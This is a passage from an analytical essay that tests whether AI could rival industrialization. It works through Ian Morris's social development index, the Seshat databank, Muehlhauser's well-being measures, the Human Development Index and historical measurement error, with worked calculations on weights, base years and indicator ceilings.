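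None of these series can extend back to 1800. No one released software then, the list of mathematical problems reflects what modern mathematicians write about, and no machine of the period could have attempted the benchmarks. Patents exist for both periods, but a surge today would be harder to interpret than the one in eighteenth-century Britain, because AI also makes patent applications easier to write.

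The closest historical match for a capability index is probably the efficiency of steam engines, which engineers measured as the work an engine did with a bushel of coal. Watt's engine was a clear jump on that measure, decades before steam had much effect on British productivity. Comparing Watt's improvement with 14 points on Epoch AI's index would require a common unit, and the usual one is what people pay for the results, which is also how GDP values output.

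## Ian Morris's social development index

Ian Morris's social development index can put steam engines and language models on one scale because energy and information technology are two of its four parts. The comparison depends heavily on how Morris combines those parts.

### Four traits and 1,000 points

Morris built the index to find out why Western countries came to dominate the world. Some historians trace the West's lead back thousands of years, while others date it to the last two centuries. To test these theories, Morris scored the leading Western and Eastern regions at intervals over 16,000 years. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. A higher score does not mean that people are better or happier.

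He measures it with four traits:

- Energy capture is the energy people take from their surroundings, per person per day.
- Organization is the population of the largest city, a rough sign of how many people a society can coordinate.
- War-making capacity is the destructive power of a society's armed forces, including their numbers, weapons, speed and supplies.
- Information technology is the spread of reading, writing and arithmetic, multiplied by a figure for the speed and reach of the available media.

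For each trait, the region with the highest level in 2000 receives 250 points, and all other regions and dates receive points in proportion. The index is the sum of the four scores, so the maximum for 2000 is 1,000 points, though later scores can be higher. Tokyo was the largest city in 2000, with 26.7 million people, so each point for city size represents 106,800 residents. New York's 16.7 million people gave the West 156.37 points for 2000, and London's 6.6 million gave it 61.80 for 1900. The West had the highest level in 2000 for each of the other three traits.

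| Year | Energy capture | Organization | War-making capacity | Information technology | Western total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 34.87 | 5.62 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 40.98 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

The nineteenth and twentieth centuries rank differently on different tests of a break.

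| Century | Absolute rise | Multiple | Growth per year | Ratio to previous rate | Extra years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1800 | 9.65 | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.5 | 50 |
| 1800–1900 | 119.61 | 3.4 | 1.21% | 5.7 | 473 |
| 1900–2000 | 736.13 | 5.3 | 1.67% | 1.4 | 38 |

The index rose more in the twentieth century, both in absolute terms and as a multiple, but its growth rate changed far more sharply in the nineteenth. If AI has to match "industrialization" on this index, the benchmark could therefore be a 3.4-fold rise over the nineteenth century, an 18-fold rise over both centuries, or a nearly sixfold jump in the growth rate.

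### The curve on a log scale

Morris warns against reading too much into the sharp turn on his linear chart. On a log chart, he writes, social development has risen almost continuously since the end of the Ice Age, and at an increasing rate. He therefore sees the period since 1800 as an extreme example of growth that had been under way for thousands of years rather than "a complete break". In a talk three years later, *The Measure of Civilization*, however, Morris (2013) said that the scores go almost vertical in the last two centuries even on a log scale.

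Morris's figures fit the later description better. The Western score grew by about 0.034 percent a year from 4000 BCE to 1 CE. It then fell as the Roman Empire collapsed and did not recover until the eighteenth century, so growth from 1 CE to 1800 averaged only 0.009 percent a year. From 1800 to 2000 the score grew by 1.44 percent a year, about forty times the rate from 4000 BCE to 1 CE.

Growth sped up before industrialization, from 0.07 percent a year in the sixteenth century to 0.14 in the seventeenth and 0.21 in the eighteenth, which gives some support to the idea of a long run-up. But each of those increases at most doubled the rate, while the next multiplied it by nearly six. The index has a break around 1800 on either kind of chart.

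### Equal points and unequal weights

Morris gave each trait 250 points, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who published an early index of this kind in 1956. Naroll weighted his traits equally because he saw no obvious reason to favor any of them. Morris adds that even if there were a good reason to give one trait more weight at one date, that would not justify using the same weights across 16,000 years, or for both East and West. In his talk, Morris said that equal weighting "may be wrong" but that he saw no other way to weight the traits.

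The traits have equal maximum scores in 2000, but each trait's influence on the index at a given date depends on its share of the total score.

| | Energy capture | Organization | War-making capacity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1800 score | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Share of the 1900 score | 59% | 36% | 3% | 2% |
| Share of the 2000 score | 28% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
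| Share of the rise, 1800–1900 | 49% | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Share of the rise, 1800–2000 | 24% | 17% | 29% | 29% |

In 1800, a 10 percent increase in energy capture would have raised the Western total by 8.2 percent, while the same increase in information technology would have raised it by less than 0.1 percent. By 2000, either would have raised it by 2.8 percent. Morris's argument against fixed weights therefore applies to his own index, even though its weights change over the centuries. Nobody chose those changes, which result from setting all the scales in 2000.

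In his review *Developing Scales of Development*, the biologist Thomas Currie (2014) found that energy generally supplies 75 percent or more of the score, even though the index gives its four traits equal points. That holds for almost every date up to 1800. By 2000, energy supplies just over a quarter of the Western score, so the index begins close to an energy series and ends as an average of four traits.

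Together, war-making and information technology account for 6 percent of the index's rise from 1800 to 1900 and 58 percent of its rise from 1800 to 2000. Only because of these two traits did the index grow by a larger multiple in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Energy and city size alone total 49.84 points in 1800, 162.05 in 1900 and 406.37 in 2000, a 3.3-fold rise followed by a 2.5-fold one. City size, which Currie considers probably the most objective of the four traits, grew 7.3-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.5-fold in the twentieth.

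In the chart in *The Second Machine Age*, about 90 percent of the rise in the East–West average between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900, and nearly a third of the total rise came from information technology. Computers and other electronic media thus account for part of the rise that Brynjolfsson and McAfee use to show how much steam mattered.

Morris considered using energy alone, since cities, armies and media all use energy. An energy-only chart looked much like the full one, with the same early Western lead and the same surge after 1800. He kept the other traits because they have grown much faster than energy since industrialization. The world's largest city quadrupled in size during the twentieth century, while energy capture per person in the West rose only about 2.5-fold. This is a fair reason to include the other traits, but including them makes the result depend on how accurately he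 measured their growth.

### Guesses about armies

Morris calls his figures for war-making capacity guesstimates. He estimates that Western capacity grew 10-fold from 1800 to 1900 and 50-fold from 1900 to 2000. Most of his evidence concerns individual weapons. A British soldier with the standard rifle of 1900 could fire 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while the American M16 fires 700 to 950. By common estimates, the power of artillery grew 20-fold over the 20th century, and that of antitank fire grew 60-fold after 1918.

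Other comparisons give much larger or much smaller ratios. In 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with about seventy times the explosive force of everything the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years. But the largest army in 2000, counting reserves, had about three times as many soldiers as the largest in 1900. There is no obvious way to combine such facts into one number, and Morris thinks a ratio of 100 for the twentieth century is just as plausible as 50.

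Morris points out that assuming a hundredfold increase in war-making capacity over the twentieth century would hardly affect the index. The Western total for 1900 would fall from 170.24 to 167.74, and the total's growth over the century would rise from 5.3-fold to 5.4-fold. The effect is small because war-making capacity scores 250 in 2000 however much it has grown, and almost nothing before then. The total is therefore robust to bad guesses about how much war-making capacity grew, but it also contains very little information about that growth.

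### Literacy times a multiplier

Morris calculates the information technology score in two steps, the first of which scores reading and mathematics skills. Each 1% of adult men who can read connected prose or do more advanced mathematics adds 0.5 points, each 1% who can manage a simple sentence or ordinary arithmetic adds 0.25, and each 1% who can only write a name or do very simple sums adds 0.15. He multiplies the men's score by an estimated ratio of women's skills to men's to get the women's score, then adds the two. If all adults are at the top level, the result is 100.

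The second step multiplies these points by 0.01 for all media before electricity, by 0.05 for the telegraph, telephone and other electrical media of 1900, and by 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000. The skill points for 1800 and 1900 in the table follow from Morris's scores and multipliers.

| Year | Skill points | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1900 | 64 | 0.05 | 3.19 |
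| 2000 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |

Between 1800 and 2000, skills rose about 3.4-fold and the multiplier rose 250-fold. Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from Morris's judgments that electrical media were about five times as capable as earlier media and that electronic media were about fifty times as capable as electrical media. Morris says he knows of no earlier attempt to measure the overall gain in the twentieth century.

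Morris did consider a more objective measure based on Moore's law, which, as he states it, says that the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information has doubled every 18 months since 1950. That implies a gain of well over a billionfold by 2000. If the West scored 250 points in 2000, its score in 1970 would be below 0.01, the smallest amount on the index. Morris finds it ridiculous to treat the information technology of the first moon landing as too primitive to measure. People also kept talking, writing letters and reading books after computers arrived, so new media added to the old ones without fully replacing them.

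Morris is right that computing power is a poor measure of what people can do with information. A computer that runs a million times as fast does not make its owner a million times better informed. But rejecting a factor of a billion does not establish that the right factor is fifty. A factor of five hundred or five thousand would also allow for the continued use of older media, and he gives no calculation that excludes them.

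Morris's treatment of printing shows how much the index depends on judgment. He gives the printing press no multiplier of its own because he thinks it mainly produced more and cheaper texts and did not transform how people stored and retrieved information. Someone could likewise give generative AI no multiplier, arguing that it mainly produces more and cheaper text. Someone who instead compared AI with computers, which Morris says transformed calculation in a way the abacus had not, could give it a multiplier in the thousands.

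### How much AI would have to add

Suppose AI raises only the information technology score, and the other Western scores stay at their 2000 levels. To match industrialization and everything that followed it, the index would have to rise by the same multiple as between 1800 and 2000:

- The multiple is 906.37 ÷ 50.63, or 17.9.
- The new total would have to be 906.37 × 17.9, or about 16,226.
- Energy, cities and war-making supply 656.37 of this, leaving 15,569 for information technology.
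- The required gain is 15,569 ÷ 250, or about 62-fold.

Morris already scores everyone in the West as having full skills, so the whole gain would have to come from the multiplier. A 62-fold gain is slightly more than the 50-fold gain he assigned to the shift from the telegraph and telephone to the internet. Matching the nineteenth century's multiple of 3.4 would take a gain of about 9.6-fold.

A different average makes the task much harder. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, so doubling any one of them has the same effect at any date. Its rise from 1800 to 2000 follows from the multiples of the four traits:

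(6.04 × 18.5 × 500 × 862)^(1/4) ≈ (48 million)^(1/4) ≈ 83

The index would then have risen 83-fold instead of 18-fold. If only information technology changes after 2000, it has to supply the whole product, so it would need to gain about 48 million-fold to match that rise and nearly 2,000-fold to match just the nineteenth century's rise.

The gap between the two averages narrows if AI raises several traits at once, for example by improving weapons or by driving an industrial expansion that uses more energy.

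| Traits that rise equally | Gain each needs, with a sum | Gain each needs, with a geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 62-fold | 48 million-fold |
| Information technology and war-making | 32-fold | 6,900-fold |
| All four | 18-fold | 83-fold |

If the index is a sum of the four traits, a huge gain in one fully makes up for the lack of change in the others. With a geometric mean, a 16-fold gain in one trait only doubles the index. A harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the weak-link models, caps how much one trait can raise the index. Even unlimited information technology would raise it by at most 28 percent if the other three traits stayed the same, so AI could never match industrialization through that trait alone.

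No single average is correct for all purposes. The geometric mean fits Morris's stated aim of equal weights better than his sum does, because the same percentage change counts equally in every trait. Currie reports that Morris also tried adding the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean, and that the comparison of East and West came out much the same. In the comparison with AI, however, the choice of average changes the required gain by a factor of almost 800,000.

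Measuring information technology by raw computing power would make it look easy for AI to rival industrialization, but only if the twentieth century were scored differently. If information technology had doubled every 18 months after 2000, it would have grown 62-fold in about nine years, before the current wave of AI, and would grow 48 million-fold in about 38 years. A consistent comparison would also use this measure for 1950 to 2000, when computing power grew a billionfold. That would raise the target only from 62 to 63 with a sum, but to more than 50 trillion with a geometric mean.

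### A later base year

The 62-fold figure also depends on 2000 as the base year. If a historian rebuilt the index in a later year, when information technology had grown 62-fold and the other traits had not changed, that later year would receive the maximum 250 points for information technology. The information technology score for 2000 would fall from 250 to 4, and the Western total for 2000 from 906 to 660. The later year would score 906 in total, only 37 percent more, although the same growth in information technology matched two centuries of growth on the original index.

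Earlier base years have the opposite effect. The next table shows the Western multiples recalculated for different base years, with 250 points given to the region that led each trait in the chosen year.

| Base year | 1800–1900 | 1900–2000 | 1800–2000 | 2000 to the later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7.7 | 47 | 362 | 39 |
| 1900 | 5.4 | 33 | 180 | 37 |
| 2000 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 18 | 18 |
| Later year | 3.3 | 4.0 | 13 | 1.4 |

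Morris's index has the same index-number problem as the British cotton example, because an early base year gives more weight to the fastest-growing traits. With 1800 as the base year, the index's 18-fold rise between 1800 and 2000 becomes 362-fold, even though the estimates of energy, cities, armies and media are unchanged.

A geometric mean avoids this problem. Changing the base year multiplies a trait's scores for every date by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio between two dates. The rise from 1800 to 2000 is therefore 83-fold with any of the four base years. But a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero. Morris gives the West no points for war-making or information technology before about 3000 BCE, so a geometric mean could not cover the first 11,000 years of his index without a special rule for zeros.

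### The forecast of 5,000 points

Morris expects both East and West to score at least 5,000 points by 2100. He assumes that the twentieth century's rates of change will continue, which he considers conservative because change seemed to be speeding up after 2000. He calls the projection linear, but if the West gained the same number of points as in the twentieth century, it would reach only about 1,640 in 2100. Continuing the same percentage growth gives about 4,800, so his line must be straight on a log scale.

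A rise to 5,000 points by 2100 would add about 4,000 points in one century, more than four times as many as in the previous 16,000 years. Morris concludes that the twenty-first century will be the greatest discontinuity in history. This is true of the absolute rise, but the growth rate would barely change, from 1.67 percent a year in the twentieth century to 1.71 percent. If AI took the index to 5,000 points by 2100, it would only continue the existing trend. A 17-fold gain in information technology would be enough to reach 5,000 points even if the other traits stopped growing.

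The same projection implies cities of 140 million people, about five times the size of Tokyo in 2000. An audience member suggested that information technology might let people spread out, so that a large city would become a sign of poor organization. Morris agreed that the link between city size and organization could well break down this century, and joked that people may have begun building such indices just as the indices were ceasing to be relevant. If AI made it easier to coordinate people who live far apart, it could improve organization while lowering the organization score.

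### What reviewers objected to

Critics of *The Measure of Civilization*, where Morris published the full index in 2013, mainly objected to what a single score leaves out. *The West and the East*, a blog review, argues that the index restates the West's rise without explaining it, because it contains nothing about institutions or culture. The review also calls Morris's projections for the coming century overblown. Currie agrees that the index cannot show why social development rose sharply during industrialization, because combining the traits discards information about which changed first and how they affected each other.

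An 18-fold rise in Morris's index does not show whether coal, science, trade or political institutions caused the rise, so it gives no reason to expect that a better supply of mental work would cause another. This seriously limits the index's use in supporting claims about AI. Morris offers an explanation based on geography, but he argues for it separately rather than deriving it from the scores.

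Currie also objects that Morris sometimes scored one region by comparing it with the other, as when he judged sixteenth-century Chinese armies to be weaker than Habsburg and Ottoman ones. This partly builds the finding that the West was ahead in war-making into the data. Extending the index to AI would create the same circularity. A historian would have to decide how much more capable AI is than the electronic media of 2000 and use that number as the multiplier. The resulting score would reflect the historian's opinion about the size of the change, adjusted for the weight the index gives to information technology.

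Currie is still largely favorable about the index. He praises Morris for making each decision explicit, so that anyone who disagrees can change a number and see the result, and he thinks the broad conclusions about East and West are reasonably safe. Comparing East and West is also less sensitive to the weakest guesses. For example, Morris used the same multiplier of 0.01 for Eastern and Western media in 1800, so an error in it would affect both regions. The error would not be offset in a comparison of 1800 with 2000.

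### Seshat's measure of social complexity

Currie helped develop an alternative, the Seshat Global History Databank, in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used the databank to compare 414 societies from 30 places around the world over about 10,000 years. The paper grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics: total population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of texts, and money.

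Turchin and colleagues combined these characteristics using principal component analysis rather than by assigning points. This statistical method finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. A single sum captured 77 percent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed to it about equally. The researchers had expected to need two sums, one for the size and hierarchy of a society and another for features such as writing and money.

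They then checked whether the pattern held across the world. They set aside the societies from one region at a time, estimated the links between characteristics from the rest, and used those links to predict the missing region's characteristics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median result ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Predictions were weakest for regions with few societies in the data.

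Turchin and colleagues' result helps explain why weights matter so little for most of the period Morris's index covers. If population, government, writing and money usually rise together, almost any weighted sum will rank societies in a similar order. Morris says his own traits also largely duplicate one another through most of history. After 1800, they grew at very different rates. By 2000, Western energy capture had grown sixfold, the largest city 19-fold, war-making capacity 500-fold and information technology 862-fold. AI might widen these differences by raising one trait long before the others.

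Seshat cannot replace Morris's index for the comparison with AI, because its data for each place end in 1900 at the latest. Extending it would also be difficult, because many of its variables record only whether a society had something, such as professional soldiers, judges or a written literature. A modern country has nearly all of these, so AI could hardly raise its score on them. Seshat's nine characteristics also leave out energy use and weapons, two of Morris's four traits.

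Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found jumps within the same data. They sorted 271 past societies by similarity and found two clearly separate groups, which contain five smaller ones. A society could therefore move up a single scale and still change fairly abruptly along the way. These results are not independent of Turchin and colleagues' work, though. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

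The databank also records warfare more systematically than Morris's estimates do. *Rise of the war machines* uses it to trace military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Better data for that period would hardly change Morris's totals, because no society before 1800 scores more than half a point for war-making. His estimates that war-making capacity grew tenfold in the nineteenth century and 50-fold in the twentieth matter far more to the comparison with AI, but the study doesn't cover those centuries.

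## Well-being indicators with upper limits

Morris's index measures what societies can do, but Luke Muehlhauser wanted to measure how well people lived. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), he asked how much human well-being differed before and after industrialization, and whether any other change in recorded history was as large. Half of his measures have upper limits, so AI might be unable to repeat industrialization's gains on them, whatever its effects.

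### Six lines on one chart

Muehlhauser listed the aspects of well-being he considered most basic, then looked for measures that he could trace back to 1000 BCE.

| Measure | What it stands for | Line before 1800 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | Assumed slow rise between 25 and 30 years | Human biology |
| GDP per person | Economic well-being | DeLong's estimates, adjusted for new goods | None |
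| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Assumed slow fall from nearly everyone | 0 percent |
| Energy capture per person | Power to act | Morris's estimates for leading regions | None |
| War-making capacity | Technology | Morris's estimates for leading regions | None |
| Share of people in democracies | Political freedom | Assumed to be zero | 100 percent |

Muehlhauser chose war-making capacity as a measure of well-being because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also move people and goods that fast.

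Muehlhauser drew all six lines on one chart, each with its own vertical scale, and compared the years before 1760 with those from 1800 to 2000. All six bend sharply upward after 1800. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialization, and its peak in the later period was about 36 years higher than its peak in the earlier one. He also marked major historical events on the chart. By his estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people, yet it had no lasting effect on any of the lines. He concluded that no other transition in recorded history was remotely similar in size to industrialization. The shift to farming might be, but it came before written records.

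He found no long-run measures of happiness or social ties, which researchers have tracked only recently. He thinks it is hard to say whether happiness would show the same bend. People who now live in conditions like those of the pre-industrial past report much lower well-being than most others, but people also adapt to their circumstances.

Three of the lines are based on assumptions for the years before 1800. The democracy dataset starts in 1800, when 0.69 percent of people lived in a democracy, and Muehlhauser put every earlier year at zero. For life expectancy, he drew a gently rising line through the range that historians consider likely. If life expectancy had kept rising by 5 years every 2,760 years, a gain of 36 years would have taken about 20,000 years. That gain would be an enormous discontinuity on the AI Impacts scale, but the 20,000-year figure is only as reliable as the line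 he assumed.

The six measures also overlap. Rijpma notes in *A composite view on inequality and well-being* that nineteenth-century poverty figures are often guesses based on GDP per person and income inequality. The poverty and GDP lines may therefore bend together partly because researchers derived the poverty figures from GDP.

### A century apart

On a chart that covers 3,000 years, bends a hundred years apart look almost simultaneous, especially on linear scales.

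Better data for recent centuries show that world life expectancy rose later than energy capture. *Augmented human development in the age of globalization* (Prados de la Escosura, 2021) puts world life expectancy at about 28 years in 1870 and 31 in 1900. The 1870 figure is within Muehlhauser's pre-industrial range and the 1900 figure is barely above it, although energy capture in the leading region more than doubled during the nineteenth century. Muehlhauser acknowledges the delay. Industry took decades to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and within each region it usually took several more decades to improve most people's lives.

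*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, a blog reply to Muehlhauser, also raises the problem of scale, but adds that readers who did the calculations found better evidence for a real change in growth during the industrial era.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose industrialization cut extreme poverty from 95 percent of the world's people to 10 percent. A later technology could lower it by at most 10 points, less than an eighth of the earlier fall, even if it made everyone a millionaire. Similarly, if half the world's people now live in democracies, that share has grown 72-fold since 1800 but can at most double from here.

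The limit depends partly on how researchers express the measure. Suppose AI then cuts extreme poverty from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| | Before industry | After industry | After AI | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In extreme poverty | 95% | 10% | 1% | 9.5-fold fall | Tenfold fall |
| Not in extreme poverty | 5% | 90% | 99% | 18-fold rise | 1.1-fold rise |

Both rows describe the same people. AI slightly outdoes industrialization in the first row and hardly matters in the second. Muehlhauser considered poverty lines as high as $20 a day and suspected that they would not change the overall historical picture. They would, however, leave AI much more room to reduce poverty.

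Life expectancy has no fixed maximum, but repeating the earlier gain of 36 years would be very hard. The World Health Organization puts world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Another 36 years would take it to about 109. Raising the world figure to 85, a level that only a few places such as Hong Kong and Monaco have passed, would add less than 12 years.

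As a rule of thumb, an adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give people the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to life expectancy. Adding 36 years would take four and a half halvings, or a roughly 23-fold cut in risk at every age. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy. AI would probably have to slow aging itself, because people saved from one disease of old age soon face the others.

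Life expectancy at birth could rise quickly if that happened, because statisticians calculate it from the current year's death rates. It could reach 109 years long before today's newborns turn that age.

Matching industrialization's gain is a much stricter test than breaking the recent trend. World life expectancy rose by about 0.27 years per year between 1975 and 2015. On the AI Impacts scale, a sudden gain of 2.7 years would be a substantial discontinuity, and a gain of 27 years would be a large one. A cancer cure would come close to the 2.7-year threshold, though Muehlhauser expects it to add less elsewhere than in the United States.

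Life expectancy has far more room to fall than to rise. A return to the 1870 level would cut it by 45 years. Covid-19 lowered world life expectancy from 73.4 years in 2019 to 71.5 in 2021, according to Jamaica Observer's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026). That erased about seven years of progress at the recent pace, but life expectancy almost recovered within two years. Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal of industrialization's gains if a catastrophe killed 15 percent of the world's people.

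### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 to track well-being more broadly than income does. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a minimum and a maximum, or "goalposts", for each of its parts:

- Health is life expectancy at birth, from 20 to 85 years.
- Education is the average of two scores, one for the years of schooling a child can expect (0 to 18) and one for the years adults have completed (0 to 15).
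- Income is gross national income per person, from $100 to $75,000 at 2021 prices, adjusted for price differences between countries.

Each score shows how far a country has moved from the minimum to the maximum:

score = (actual − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For income, UNDP uses the logarithms of a country's income and of the minimum and maximum incomes on its scale, because an extra dollar probably does less to expand people's options as they get richer. Each doubling of income therefore adds the same amount to the score, about 0.105. The HDI is the geometric mean of the health, education and income scores, which is the cube root of their product. In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. It scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, giving it an HDI of 0.515.

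The HDI doesn't count income per person above $75,000, a limit that Norway and eight other countries had already passed in 2023. Doubling Benin's income would raise its HDI to about 0.546, but doubling Norway's would add nothing directly. Even if Norway's economy grew by 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, its HDI would rise only if people also lived longer or got more schooling. According to Prados de la Escosura, UNDP chose this limit because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had found no improvement in emotional well-being above $75,000.

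The formula also sets an exchange rate between income and life expectancy. Prados de la Escosura reports the economist Martin Ravallion's objection that the HDI values extra years of life far more highly in rich countries than in poor ones. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as about $355 of extra income per person. In a country with an income of $60,000 per person and a life expectancy of 82, the equivalent is about $6,500. Prados de la Escosura replies that the high figure means extra income does little for people's capabilities in rich countries.

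UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, this is the slowest progress since the index began. At the new pace, the world will reach 0.800, UNDP's threshold for very high human development, around 2060 instead of 2030. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* links the weak recovery to conflict, food shortages and an unstable climate, so the slowdown is poor evidence about AI.

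Those dates imply a current world score of about 0.77. If AI raised it to the maximum of 1 overnight, the gain of 0.23 would equal 46 years of progress at the pace before 2020, less than the 100 years that AI Impacts calls large. At the 2025 pace, the same gain would equal 230 years.

UNDP can also change the limits. Its *Human Development Report 1994* set them at 25 and 85 years for life expectancy and $200 and $40,000 for income. If UNDP raised the upper limit for life expectancy to 120, the world's health score would fall from 0.82 to 0.53 without anyone's health changing. Past gains would look smaller and future gains would have more room, as with a later base year in Morris's index.

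### Fastest progress in the twentieth century

Prados de la Escosura extended the Human Development Index back to 1870 and added a fourth component for political and civil liberties. His index, the geometric mean of the four components, rises 5.3-fold from 1870 to 2015. Their arithmetic mean rises only 3.4-fold.

| Period | From | To | Growth per year | Points gained per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
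| 1870–1913 | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.115 | 0.193 | 1.4% | 0.021 |
| 1950–1975 | 0.193 | 0.266 | 1.3% | 0.029 |
| 1975–2015 | 0.266 | 0.409 | 1.1% | 0.036 |

Percentage growth was fastest between 1913 and 1950, which included two world wars and the Great Depression. GDP per person grew more slowly in those years, but health and schooling improved across much of the world. Prados de la Escosura attributes much of the gain to the international spread of the epidemiological transition, in which progress in medicine and public health brought infectious disease under control. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialization was the main cause of the gains he charts, but says this is quite plausibly wrong.

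The explanation of this period also changed with the index. In *World Human Development*, Prados de la Escosura (2015) found that education did the most to help poorer regions catch up with rich ones between 1913 and 1970, but in the 2021 version, longer lives contributed the most.

The OECD's *How Was Life?* tracks ten aspects of well-being since 1820, including wages, height, personal security and the environment. Rijpma's chapter in the second volume adds extreme poverty and working hours. Extreme poverty fell fastest in the 1950s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, by at least five percentage points a decade on average. Industrial workers commonly worked 60 hours a week in the nineteenth century, and hours fell most in the first half of the twentieth.

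Rijpma combines the indicators with a statistical model that gives more weight to those that move together. He acknowledges that such a model can give too little weight to an indicator that captures something unique. The composite could therefore understate the change if AI greatly improved one aspect of life while the others stayed the same.

Upper limits also help explain when the fastest gains occurred, because an indicator that starts near its floor and ends near its ceiling has to rise fastest somewhere in between. World life expectancy rose fastest between 1950 and 1975, and in the early 1960s it passed 52.5 years, halfway between the HDI's minimum and maximum values.

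### Counting gains near the ceiling

A ten-year gain adds 0.15 to the HDI's health score whether life expectancy rises from 30 to 40 or from 70 to 80. Prados de la Escosura thinks the second gain should count for more, and uses a formula by the economist Nanak Kakwani. With x for life expectancy and the HDI's goalposts,

score = 1 − ln(85 − x) ÷ ln(65)

Each halving of the distance to 85 adds about 0.17. A rise from 30 to 40 adds 0.05, while a rise from 70 to 80 adds 0.26. The next table shows the results of both methods for world life expectancy.

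| Period | From | To | Years gained per decade | Kakwani points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 1913–1950 | 32.9 | 49.2 | 4.4 | 0.024 |
| 1950–1975 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 4.8 | 0.039 |
| 1975–2015 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 2.7 | 0.035 |

Measured in years, progress was much faster in 1913–1950 than in 1975–2015. Kakwani's formula reverses their order.

The formula also makes it far easier for gains from AI to rival those of the past. A rise in life expectancy from 73.3 to 84 years would add 0.59 points, about 1.6 times as much as the 45-year rise since 1870 added. This result depends on the ceiling of 85 years. With a ceiling of 120, the same rise would add only about 0.4 times as much as the earlier one. Prados de la Escosura writes that the score is 1 at the maximum, but the formula reaches 1 at 84 years and then goes to infinity as life expectancy approaches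 85.

He defends the formula by arguing that people who live longer are also healthier at each age, so an extra year of life expectancy is worth more when life expectancy is already high. Data on healthy life expectancy support this, but they start only in 1990. Using the formula is also an ethical choice. In poor countries, most gains in life expectancy come from saving children, while in rich countries they come from treating older people. Kakwani's formula therefore gives more weight to progress that mostly benefits the old.

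### The case for and against well-being measures

Well-being measures track what people care about. A parent in 1800 had good reason to value a child's survival more than another ton of coal. A better missile raises Morris's score without making anyone's life longer or happier. Life expectancy also avoids the index-number problem, because years of life can be counted without assigning them prices. If AI raised output enormously but people's lives were no longer, freer or happier, many would hesitate to call it a second industrial revolution.

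These measures respond late. In 1870, Britain had railways, steamships and a coal-powered economy, but world life expectancy was still about 28. Anyone who judged industrialization by that figure would have concluded that little had happened.

These indicators can also miss changes in who holds power. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems could gain decisive influence before economic output responds, and the HDI would be no better than GDP at detecting this. A country whose people were healthy, educated and rich could score close to 1 after they had lost all control over their government. Prados de la Escosura's version would reflect the loss if elections, courts or civil liberties weakened, but not if those institutions kept working while the important decisions were made elsewhere.

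## How measurement error changes the verdict

The choice of series, weights and base year can change the verdict on AI even if every figure is correct. But most figures for dates before 1900 are estimates, and an error in one of them can create a false break in the series, hide a real one or shift its date by a century.

### Random and systematic errors

In *A Plea for Errors*, Feinstein and Thomas (2001) argue that historians should publish a margin of error with every series. A random error, such as a customs clerk miscopying a number, is as likely to make a figure too high as too low. A systematic error pushes every figure in the same direction. For example, a historian who counts deaths from Church of England burial registers will miss people who belonged to other churches.

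If a systematic error is the same percentage at every date, it changes the level of a series but not its growth rate. Suppose all of Morris's energy figures are 20 percent too low. The true rise in the nineteenth century would then be 67,500 kilocalories per person per day instead of 54,000. Energy capture would still have grown 2.42-fold, or 0.88 percent a year, because the error cancels when one figure is divided by another.

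A systematic error that changes over time affects measured growth. Wood and other plant materials supplied 25,000 of Morris's 38,000 kilocalories in 1800 and 43,000 of his 92,000 in 1900. A historian who left them out would miss two-thirds of the total in 1800 but less than half in 1900. Energy capture would seem to rise from 13,000 to 49,000 kilocalories, or 1.33 percent a year.

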